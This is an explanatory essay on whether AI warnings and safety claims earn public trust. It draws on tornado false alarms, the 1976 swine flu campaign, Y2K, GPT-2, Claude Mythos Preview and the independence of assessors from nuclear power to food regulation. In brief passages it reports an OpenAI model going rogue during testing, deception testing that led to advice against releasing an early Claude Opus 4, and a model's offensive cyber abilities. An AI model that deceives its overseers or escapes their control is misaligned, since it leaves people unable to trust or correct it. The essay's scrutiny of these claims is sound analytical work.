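In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but denied that warnings were the main cause. He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and wrote that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of always looking for a new way to exploit them, with AI only the latest example. He thought an upbeat marketing campaign would fail because people are tired of hearing that AI will cure cancer, and that what would work is "actually curing cancer".

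Amodei has an obvious interest in clearing his warnings of blame, but the evidence partly supports him. Most people in the polls distrust the companies on much more than extinction, and general pessimism about AI hardly changed after the executives' warnings in 2026. The large rise in concern in 2023 is harder to interpret because it followed both the release of ChatGPT and a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to that from nuclear war, which Altman, Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind signed that spring.

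Gioino thinks Amodei is hurting himself by talking about safety at all. By the 1930s, airlines avoided showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work in their advertisements, because these might remind people of crashes. They eventually also stopped using the word "safe". By this reasoning, a company that keeps saying it takes safety seriously makes people wonder what could go wrong.

This advice is sensible for advertising but risky for a company that believes its product could cause a catastrophe. The tobacco companies also avoided discussing dangers they recognised in private, and people judged them much more harshly once lawsuits made their documents public. If an AI lab kept quiet now, a future court could find similar evidence in its emails.

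If an AI company cured cancer, that would be good evidence of its ability and might convince some people that it means well, but it would not show that the company could control its next model. Someone whose life the treatment had saved could be grateful and still want to know why the company was building something its own chief executive feared.

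## Do warnings that do not come true cost experts their credibility?

Anyone who warns about AI takes the risk that the disaster won't happen. In December 2024 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world kept not ending. But a disaster can fail to arrive for several reasons, and they reflect very differently on the person who warned of it:

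- In a *false alarm*, the speaker said that something would happen by a certain time and it didn't, as when a forecaster warns of a tornado that never forms.
- In an *averted danger*, people acted on the warning and prevented the harm, as when a town repairs a dam after an engineer finds a crack.
- An *untested warning* gave the disaster only a small chance, or a date that is still to come, so a quiet period doesn't show that it was wrong.

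### Tornado warnings

Weather forecasters issue enough warnings for researchers to measure how often they are false alarms. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. About three in four of its tornado warnings have been false alarms, a share known as the false-alarm ratio.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) examined American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Casualty records do not show how people responded to warnings, so they cannot confirm the obvious explanation that people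 in these areas had stopped taking shelter.

In a large regional survey reported in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), people who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the weather service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical storm. Respondents' impressions of the system's accuracy partly reflected its real record.

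For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 storms or warnings and asked what they had done. The odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower for every ten percentage points on their county's false-alarm ratio. Yet people had little idea how high the ratio was. Most of the areas had ratios above 50%, but 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, regardless of the actual local ratio.

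Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) used four surveys, covering about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, to study responses to tornado warnings. The share of a county's warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to take it.

Both results have weaknesses. Trainor and colleagues interviewed hundreds of people but in only 17 places, and they did not adjust for the strength of each storm, so some other difference between the places might explain their result. In the study by Lim and colleagues, the average county's false alarm ratio was almost 90%, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every recorded warning had been a false alarm. With so little variation between counties, the surveys could easily have missed a modest effect. False alarms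 probably do make people somewhat less likely to act, but none of these studies suggests that people ignore a source because most of its warnings are false alarms.

People may forgive forecasters for false alarms because they see why the warnings were reasonable. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents what a false alarm was, 41% described a justified warning about a storm that then weakened or changed course. Another 35% described an unjustified warning, and a few of them said that forecasters lied.

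### How many false alarms are too many?

Warnings can be justified even when three in four turn out to be false alarms. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which students ran an imaginary company that kept roads free of ice. Spreading salt cost $1,000 a night, and leaving the road unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. The company should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%, because 20% of $5,000 is $1,000. If the chance is 25% on each of a hundred nights, it should salt on all of them, even though about 75 will stay above freezing.

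Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which 354 students received advice on whether to salt roads against ice. One group's advice used the best threshold for recommending salt, and 29 of its 45 recommendations were false alarms. A second group received more cautious advice, with 38 false alarms in 56 recommendations. The second group followed the advice less often and earned less. But very low false-alarm rates also led to worse decisions, because achieving them means not recommending salt on some nights that turn out to be icy. Telling students the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

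The weather service faces the same choice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters began to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning, which reduced false alarms but made them miss more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and short notice caused about the same number of casualties, so the service can't save lives just by trading one for the other.

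Experts may lose less credibility over warnings that do not come true if they state probabilities. In two experiments described in PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, people trusted tornado warnings more when they included the chance of a tornado than when they only outlined the area at risk. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* similarly argues that people stop complying with volcano alerts mainly when they treat the alerts as yes-or-no predictions. It adds that scientists have faced lasting criticism for failing to warn, as at Ontake in Japan in 2014.

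### How forecasters build a record

A single outcome can almost never show that a probability forecast was wrong. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and the day is dry, the forecast may still have been good. But it should rain on about 30 of every 100 days that get this forecast, and anyone can check that by keeping a record.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 90% chance of rain scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it doesn't, so the score penalises false confidence heavily. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whether or not it rains.

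The number of forecasts matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose a listener is undecided about whether a forecaster is honest or exaggerates, so that a "30%" chance of rain really means 15%. If it rains on three of the first ten "30%" days, the listener should be 67% sure that the forecaster is honest. If it rains on 30 of the first hundred, the listener should be more than 99.9% sure. A local forecaster can gather this much evidence in a year or so, but nobody can gather it for pandemic forecasts.

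### Swine flu, 1976

Early in 1976 a new influenza virus infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that it resembled the virus scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Sencer headed the Center for Disease Control, the federal agency that recommended vaccinating the whole country, and Millar ran its flu programme.

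Scientists involved in the decision privately put the chance of a pandemic at anywhere from 2% to 20%. By the time the warning reached the White House, officials were describing a possible pandemic as an expected one, much as British officials later described a "remote" risk as "safe". The health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that there was evidence of a major epidemic that autumn, and that projections showed the virus killing a million Americans. In March President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate everyone.

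The pandemic never came, but doctors began to report cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people, and the government suspended the campaign in December. By then 45 million people had been vaccinated, according to Sencer in *Swine-Origin Influenza*. Later studies estimated about one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 450 cases.

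Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes a lasting public backlash against flu vaccination, but it is hard to say how much of this the failed warning caused. The campaign had also assured people that the vaccine was safe, and the nerve disorder directly undermined that assurance. Confidence had suffered even before the first injection. Klein recounts that Congress agreed to protect manufacturers against claims over bad reactions, which Sencer and Millar later thought had made people doubt the vaccine. If the pandemic had arrived, people might have accepted 450 cases of a nerve disorder because the vaccine was preventing far more deaths.

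The government could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus reappeared. Sencer's agency decided against this because flu might spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. In 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that health officials who act on very limited data set dates in advance for a formal review. Officials who say at the start what evidence would stop a campaign can later stop it without seeming to have lost an argument.

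### The year-2000 bug

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that these programs would read "00" as 1900 on 1 January 2000. Some people predicted that power grids and banks would fail. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and the United States and Russia worked together to keep date errors in their early-warning systems from causing a nuclear scare. Very little went wrong on the day, and many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

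New Year's Day 2000 would have been quiet whether the danger was imaginary or engineers had fixed a real one. To tell which, you have to look at computers that nobody repaired. Before 2000, engineers tested unrepaired computers by setting their clocks forward, and they found many programs that failed. One faulty program, in a Sheffield hospital laboratory, was missed. Its date error miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

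Sceptics reply that countries such as Italy and South Korea spent much less on fixing the Y2K bug and had few problems. That is decent evidence that some of the money was wasted, but not all of it, because these countries depended less on old software and could buy products that American companies had already corrected. The sensible conclusion is that the bug was real and the engineers who warned about payroll systems deserved more credit than they got, but that the predictions of collapse were exaggerated and people who stockpiled supplies were given too much credit.

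### A quiet decade

Warnings of catastrophe from AI are harder to judge, because the event is rare and can't be tested by setting a clock forward. Suppose one expert puts the chance of disaster in the next ten years at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. A listener thinks that one of them is right and has no idea which. Ten years pass without a disaster. The first expert thought this outcome was 90% likely and the second thought it was 99.9% likely, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the first is right becomes:

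0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 47%

The listener has learned almost nothing about which expert is right. If no disaster occurred and both experts kept giving the same figures, the listener's confidence in the first expert would take about 280 years to fall to 5%. A single disaster would raise it to 99%.

A decade without the predicted event is much stronger evidence against a confident warning than against a tentative one. In the table, the second expert's estimate stays at 0.1% while the first expert's changes.

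| First expert's chance of disaster | Chance that the first expert is right after a quiet decade |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Roose's remark suggests that some people treat even a year or two without a catastrophe as strong evidence against a warning. If the chance is spread evenly over the decade, one quiet year should lower the listener's confidence only from 50% to 49.7%. People may overreact partly because warnings lose their qualifications as easily as reassurances do, so people remember a 10% chance as a firm prediction.

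The calculation leaves out one point in the sceptics' favour, which is that big disasters often follow smaller ones. Suppose the first expert's view implies an 80% chance of at least one serious accident during the decade, and the second's implies 30%. If no serious accident happens, the chance that the first expert is right falls from 50% to 22%. If at least one happens, it rises to 73%. Someone who fears a rare catastrophe can therefore give listeners something to check by saying which smaller accidents they expect first.

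### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, and said it would publish only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

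Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was creating hype, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, while people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the caution. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By then several outside researchers had reproduced the work in whole or in part. OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it couldn't be aware of every threat. Extremism researchers had shown they could adapt the model to produce propaganda. In a test at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 they gave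 text from the version already available, so holding back the full model was achieving little.

OpenAI's warning was close to a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. Delaying the full release probably didn't prevent much harm, since nothing notable happened after it either. But the warning was right, though early, about language models in general. Criminals and propagandists later used much better models for most of the purposes on OpenAI's list.

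People mostly remember a stronger claim than the one OpenAI made about GPT-2. OpenAI said that it was concerned about misuse and unsure what to do, which is hard to prove wrong. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says that OpenAI declared the model "too dangerous to release", which became the usual summary even though the announcement didn't use the phrase. That claim looked foolish nine months later, when OpenAI released the model.

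### Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years later, Anthropic had much better evidence of danger when it held back a model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model so they could repair their software first.

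Outsiders could check several of these claims. The software's maintainers had already fixed the flaws that Anthropic described in detail. For many others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that is computed from a document but does not reveal its contents. When Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since April. Anthropic also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned.

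Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't say whether the model could break into a well-protected one.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, or working out how to use it in an attack. On about fifteen tests combined, mostly of exploiting flaws, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Epoch AI called this a major advance.

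The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded more than three and a half times as many serious flaws as they had on average in 2025. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much searching. In curl, which was already heavily checked, including with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and reported four false positives.

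| What Anthropic said in April | Evidence by June |
|---|---|
| The model is a leap in exploiting flaws | Strong |
| The model is a leap in finding flaws | Mixed, because spending rose at the same time |
| Other developers will soon have similar abilities | Some, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close to an early version of the model |
| The consequences could be severe | Untested |

Sceptics pointed out that the release of GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe. This was weak evidence, partly because GPT-5.5 had matched an early version of Mythos Preview, and the version that Anthropic's partners used was considerably better at exploiting flaws. The partners' software repairs also make the last claim in the table hard to score. If no disastrous attack occurs, the repairs may have prevented one, or one may never have been likely. As with the year-2000 bug, researchers could learn more by looking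 at organisations that did not make the repairs.

Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this class once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and in June it released some for general use, with safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, treated the release as proof of a publicity stunt and compared it to GPT-2. Whether the April warning was a false alarm depends on how well the safeguards worked. Still, a reader who remembered only that the model was too dangerous for the public, and saw a similar one on sale two months later, would understandably take the next warning less seriously.

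### Which AI warnings can anyone score?

A warning is easy to check if it names an event, a date and a way of measuring the result. Many AI warnings lack at least one of these.

| Warning | When anyone could score it |
|---|---|
| This model can find severe flaws in widely used software | Within months, as maintainers confirm and fix them |
| Other companies will match this model within a year | After a year, by giving the models the same tests |
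| AI will increase phishing | In a year or two, if people agree beforehand how to count it |
| Machines will be smarter than people in 5 to 20 years (Geoffrey Hinton, 2023) | Not before 2043, if it hasn't happened |
| The chance of extinction within ten years is above 10% (Evan Hubinger, 2026) | Hardly at all, since a quiet decade is weak evidence |
| There will be a catastrophe unless governments act | Only if governments do not act |

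People also mistake proposals for predictions. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, recommended strict precautions for AI models trained with more than 10²³ calculations. Meta had already published one above that threshold, and no disaster followed. This doesn't refute the proposal, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the harm never happens. But a threshold that ordinary products exceed without trouble looks like a failed prediction, so a group that sets it too low loses some of the credibility it would lose by raising a false alarm.

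Experts whose main warning can't be tested can still make short-term predictions that can. For example, skilled forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, and it did. If a rival had given it 23%, a listener who started out undecided between them should have become 91% confident in the rival. That is a far bigger change than a decade without the feared disaster would justify. But that confidence should apply mainly to predictions of how fast AI will improve, because someone can be very good at predicting next year's test scores and have no special insight into whether a superhuman machine would turn on people.

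## Does independent scrutiny make safety claims believed?

Most people can't test an AI model, or wait decades to see whether a warning comes true, but they can ask whether anyone outside the company has checked its claims. In September 2026, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards. It is less clear what they would accept as independent. A company can truthfully say that outsiders tested its model even if it hired the testers, chose what they tested and vetoed their report.

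### Five questions about an assessor

*Institutional independence* is an assessor's freedom from those it assesses. An assessor can be free in some ways and not in others, so it helps to ask five questions:

- Who pays the assessor, and can they stop paying if they dislike its findings?
- Who appoints and dismisses its leaders?
- What may it inspect without permission?
- May it publish its findings without permission?
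- Can it stop anything, such as a flight or a product launch?

The power to stop something is separate from independence, since a regulator that always obeys the industry may have it. But assessors without that power, such as university scientists who answer to nobody, have to rely on someone else to act on bad news.

A calculation shows why the right to publish matters. Suppose companies build 2,000 AI models, of which 200 are dangerous, and give half of the dangerous models and half of the safe ones to an assessor as accurate as the disinterested speaker described earlier. The assessor clears 901 models, 10 of which are dangerous, and judges the other 99 dangerous, correctly in 90 cases.

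If the companies can block bad reports, the 901 good ones are as reliable as before, but the 99 condemned models look the same as the 1,000 that nobody tested. Someone who sees no report on a model should put the chance that it is dangerous at 17%, even though the chance for a condemned model is 91%. Medical journals dealt with a similar problem by refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, so that readers could notice when results failed to appear. AI companies could likewise announce each outside test when it begins.

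Letting a company choose its assessors also makes their clearance less reliable. If the company can try three assessors and publish only a report that clears its model, a dangerous model has three chances to be cleared. If the assessors' mistakes are independent, the share of cleared models that are dangerous rises from 1.1% to 2.9%. It rises further if assessors become lenient because they want to be hired again.

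### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. The commissioners who wanted utilities to build reactors also decided whether each reactor was safe enough and what the public would learn about the risks.

In the mid-1960s the commission updated a 1957 study of the worst accident a reactor could have. The results looked worse than before, partly because reactors had become much bigger. The commission did not publish them, and they became public only in 1973. At public hearings in 1972, experts from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its assurances about emergency cooling systems. The commission had money, skill and the power to refuse a licence, but its critics could reasonably question its independence.

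Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited much of its staff. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced how the regulator worked, despite its new mission. People who distrusted nuclear power therefore had little reason to notice a difference.

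The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now gets most of its budget from fees paid by the companies it regulates. The law sets these fees, so a company can't withhold them after a bad inspection, which makes the conflict of interest less serious than it sounds. Who funds an assessor therefore matters less than whether the funder can withdraw the money.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aircraft makers do much of their regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets companies such as Boeing select employees to check designs on its behalf. In 2019 the FAA told Congress that doing all this work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

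Boeing's checkers knew its aircraft well and could inspect almost anything, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

The 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing made this software much more powerful during development. The transport department's inspector general later found that key FAA engineers had not known about the change. Faulty readings set off the software before crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

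After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The public learned of this estimate only in December 2019, when a congressional committee released it.

The FAA lost credibility with other regulators, who had long relied on its approvals. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed a day later, while the FAA was still saying it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. Europe's regulator then did its own review before letting the MAX fly again.

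The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft accidents in the United States and has been fully independent of the transport department since 1975. It can examine wreckage, demand records and publish its findings, but it cannot ground aircraft or write rules. Manufacturers help it gather facts because they know their aircraft best, but it keeps them out of the analysis. The board does not approve aircraft, so it can criticise an approval without admitting a mistake of its own. In September 2019 it criticised Boeing's and the FAA's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react if the 737 MAX's flight-control software activated by mistake.

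The arrangement shows that an assessor can use a company's expertise while keeping control of the conclusions. It is harder to show that passengers trust flying because of the board, since most have seen planes land safely all their lives and many have probably never heard of the board.

### A second opinion in New Mexico

In the 1970s the US government began planning to bury plutonium-contaminated waste in salt beds about 650 metres below the New Mexico desert. The energy department both promoted the site, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, and vouched for its safety. In 1978 New Mexico set up the Environmental Evaluation Group, a small team of scientists and engineers, to review the department's work.

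The energy department paid for the group, but the state, and later a state university, employed its staff. They read the department's studies, took their own environmental measurements and published their reports without asking permission. They could not stop the project, but they could draw attention to its weaknesses. For example, they objected to the containers the department planned to use for carrying waste by road, partly because the design had only one layer of containment. The department switched to containers with two layers.

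The site opened in 1999. In *Reversing Nuclear Opposition* (2011), Hank Jenkins-Smith and colleagues analysed 35 surveys of New Mexico residents from 1990 to 2001 and found that public acceptance grew as the project passed its formal approvals, and grew most when it opened. The group's reviews were only one part of that process, since the federal Environmental Protection Agency also had to certify the site. Residents may also have got used to the idea. The surveys are consistent with outside scrutiny having helped, but they can't isolate its effect.

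The group had been free to publish for 26 years, but it depended on the energy department for its budget. In 2004 the department stopped paying, and the group closed. Ten years later a drum of waste burst underground and released radiation, which shut the site for almost three years. The group might not have prevented this, because the mistake happened at the laboratory that packed the drum. But New Mexico no longer had its own team to tell people what had gone wrong.

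| Assessor | Who pays | Who appoints | What it may inspect | Publishes freely? | Can stop things? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission's safety staff | Federal government | A commission that also promoted reactors | Reactors and plans | No | Yes |
| Boeing's certification staff | Boeing | Boeing, under FAA supervision | Boeing's designs | No | They could refuse to sign |
| National Transportation Safety Board | Federal government | The president and Senate | Wreckage and records | Yes | No |
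| New Mexico's group | Energy department | The state, later a university | Federal studies and its own samples | Yes | No |

### The Food Standards Agency

Britain is a better place to study trust, because it set up an independent food regulator partly to win back public confidence, then surveyed people about it for 25 years. The government created the Food Standards Agency in April 2000, after the BSE crisis. Until then the agriculture ministry had been responsible for both farmers' interests and food safety, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had been responsible for both reactors and the safety of people living near them.

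The agency is a government department without a minister in charge. The National Audit Office's *Improving Service Delivery* (2003) explains that the agency could publish advice without getting political agreement first, which officials during the BSE crisis could not do. It posted its research findings online and put lay members on its scientific committees. Ministers still appoint its board and can reduce its responsibilities, as a new government did in 2010 when it moved nutrition policy in England to the health department.

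The agency can investigate food incidents and take action against slaughterhouses, but local councils do most of the enforcement. In 2001–02 it investigated 506 incidents and issued 47 hazard warnings to councils, some of which led to products coming off the shelves.

John Krebs, a zoologist and the first chairman of the UK's Food Standards Agency, wrote in Science in Parliament (2005) that its board made every decision on food policy in public, usually in front of 50 to 100 observers. Another 1,800 people watched his last meeting online. He contrasted this with the older approach of "decide, announce and defend", and said the agency was always honest about the limits of the science, for example on whether BSE had infected sheep.

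The approach was tested in 2001, when scientists who seemed close to showing that BSE had got into British sheep turned out to have been testing cattle brains by mistake. The agency had described the danger as possible but unproven, so it had no firm claim to withdraw.

### What the surveys found

The agency's early ratings look impressive. A minister told Parliament that 71% of consumers had heard of the agency and about 80% of those trusted it (Hansard, 2002). The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament and is independent of the government, reported a later survey in which 60% of the whole population were confident in the agency's role in protecting health, up from 50% in 2000.

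| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Everyone | 50% confident in its role |
| Published February 2002 | People who had heard of it | About 80% trusted it |
| Late 2002 | Everyone | 60% confident in its role |
| November 2019 | People who had heard of it | 73% trusted it |
| Late 2022 | People who knew something about it | 78% trusted it |
| Mid-2023 | People who knew something about it | 69% trusted it |
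| Summer 2025 | People who knew something about it | 79% trusted it |

These figures don't form a single trend, because the questions and the people answering them changed. For instance, 80% of the 71% who had heard of the agency comes to about 57% of all consumers. The Food Standards Agency's *Public Attitudes Tracker* (2020), a survey of 2,101 adults, found that 78% had heard of the agency in November 2019 and 73% of those trusted it, which is also about 57% of everyone surveyed. Despite the different methods, the agency seems to have won a fair amount of trust quickly and then kept it.

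Nobody knows how much higher this was than before the agency existed, because the agriculture ministry had carried out no similar surveys, according to Hansard. Even the 2000 figure describes opinion after the agency had opened. Krebs cited a 2003 Norwegian study that found that public confidence in food safety was higher in Britain than in five other European countries. That is encouraging for a country that had been through BSE, but Krebs was describing his own agency's success.

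### How much did independence matter?

According to the National Audit Office, 60% of people were confident in the agency's role but only a third thought it gave independent and unbiased information, so at least 27% were confident in its role without thinking its information independent and unbiased. More people thought the agency reflected the views of the government (28%) or the food industry (23%) than those of consumers (19%).

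The public was no clearer about this after two decades. In 2019, 46% of people who had heard of the agency described it as a government department, while 31% called it an independent regulator. It is a department that works at arm's length from ministers, so both answers are defensible, but the split suggests that the public had barely noticed its unusual status. Asked how the agency would behave, 69% thought it very likely to act during a food poisoning outbreak, 59% to put the public first, and 46% to be impartial.

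People may judge a regulator mainly by whether it seems able and willing to protect them. *Trust in a changing world* (Etienne, McEntaggart and Rigoni, 2018) reviewed about 150 sources on trust in food and found that independence was very important, but so were ability and goodwill. It reports that people trust outside certification schemes more than industry-run ones, but that an honest body will struggle to win trust if it seems incompetent. It also warns against treating transparency as a "silver bullet", because detailed information can make a regulator look confused. The Food Standards Agency commissioned the review, although this warning reflects poorly on the agency's own emphasis on openness.

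The ban on suspect feed had reduced BSE in cattle long before 2000, and the controls on beef were much tighter. Even a ministry that kept the old structure might have regained some trust just because the scandal was receding. Concern faded in a similar way after tests in 2013 found horse meat in products sold as beef. In the agency's trackers, the share of people who named horse meat as a concern without prompting fell from 5% to 2% and then to 1%.

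The Food Standards Agency's *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System* reports that trust in the agency fell by nine points between late 2022 and mid-2023, although distrust stayed low. Most people whose answers changed now said they neither trusted nor distrusted the agency. Demographic differences could not account for the fall.

Trust in government was also falling, amid heavy coverage of misconduct by politicians. If people had clearly separated the agency from ministers, a political scandal should have done it little harm. Staff at other public bodies told the researchers they worried that such scandals would harm them, because the public might see them as too close to party politics. But confidence in the food supply chain also fell, from 76% to 68%, and more people raised concerns about food unprompted. Food prices in Britain had risen by about 19% in the year to March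 2023, and people annoyed about the cost of their shopping may have given lower ratings to everyone connected with it.

Trust rose again, slipped before the 2024 general election, and had recovered by 2025. The Food Standards Agency's (2026) *Food and You 2 Wave 11 Key Findings* put it at 79% and reported improvements in all its measures of trust. The survey covered 5,898 adults between May and August. The agency's legal independence changed little throughout, so it can't explain either the fall or the recovery.

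Independence probably helped indirectly. An agency that can publish without asking a minister has less reason to say "safe" when it means "probably safe", so it is less likely to give reassurances it later has to retract. People can benefit from this without knowing how the agency's board works, as long as they notice over the years that there hasn't been another crisis like BSE.

### Safety reports and David Robinson

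Frontier labs usually publish a safety report, often called a system card, with each major model. The staff who write it have far better access than any outsider. They can test unfinished versions, read internal messages and ask the engineers what went wrong. But the company appoints and pays them and decides what to publish, so they are more like Boeing's certification staff than accident investigators.

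David Robinson had one of these jobs for part of his three and a half years at OpenAI. He helped draft OpenAI's framework for managing severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. In October 2026 he announced in *The Atlantic* that he had quit. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he thought AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He wrote that OpenAI relied on releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared.

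Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation by planning slowly and building in layers of backup, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He pointed to OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He also described his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who tried to make good choices.

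OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers.

Some evidence supports this reply. Constantin reports that in the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests. Cancelling a launch is a more credible signal than publishing a report because the company gives up more. But outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI has held models back, or how often it has gone ahead despite its safety staff's doubts.

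In these accounts, Robinson criticises OpenAI's speed and care but does not accuse it of falsifying its reports. A report can describe every test accurately and still omit that the team had too little time. Robinson was well placed to judge this, but he spoke publicly only after he left. An employee who has to resign before criticising the company can see its work closely but has almost no freedom to publish what they find.

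### Outside evaluators

Companies also invite outsiders to test models before release. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one way a company could influence an evaluation, but others remain. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025), METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report because it drew on sensitive information. It added that its other published reports had not required such approval.

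METR disclosed OpenAI's approval of the report, so readers can take it into account. In return for that approval, OpenAI had shared useful information that evaluators rarely see. Companies will often show an outsider more if they can control what the outsider later says, so the best-informed evaluators may be the least free to speak.

Evaluators can't stop a release either, but they can give a company unwelcome advice. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it. Anthropic published this advice in its safety report and said it had since trained the model further. The episode reflects well on both, but the public learned of the advice because Anthropic chose to publish it.

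### Government institutes and the European Commission

Britain's AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded part of the government's science and technology department, so a lab can't cut its budget. It has published detailed findings about models such as Claude Mythos Preview, but it is not a regulator and has relied on companies to give it access voluntarily. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government paper that announced the institute, explained that its tests would not certify any system as safe, because the available methods might not justify that conclusion. A company that advertises its model as government-tested may therefore imply more than the government has claimed.

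The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In 2024, under an earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. The department renamed it in June 2025 and also told it to defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation and help the United States lead in setting international standards. The centre therefore has a duty to help the companies whose models it tests. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same basic problem. The centre's staff may still test models rigorously, but sceptics have an obvious reason to doubt a favourable result.

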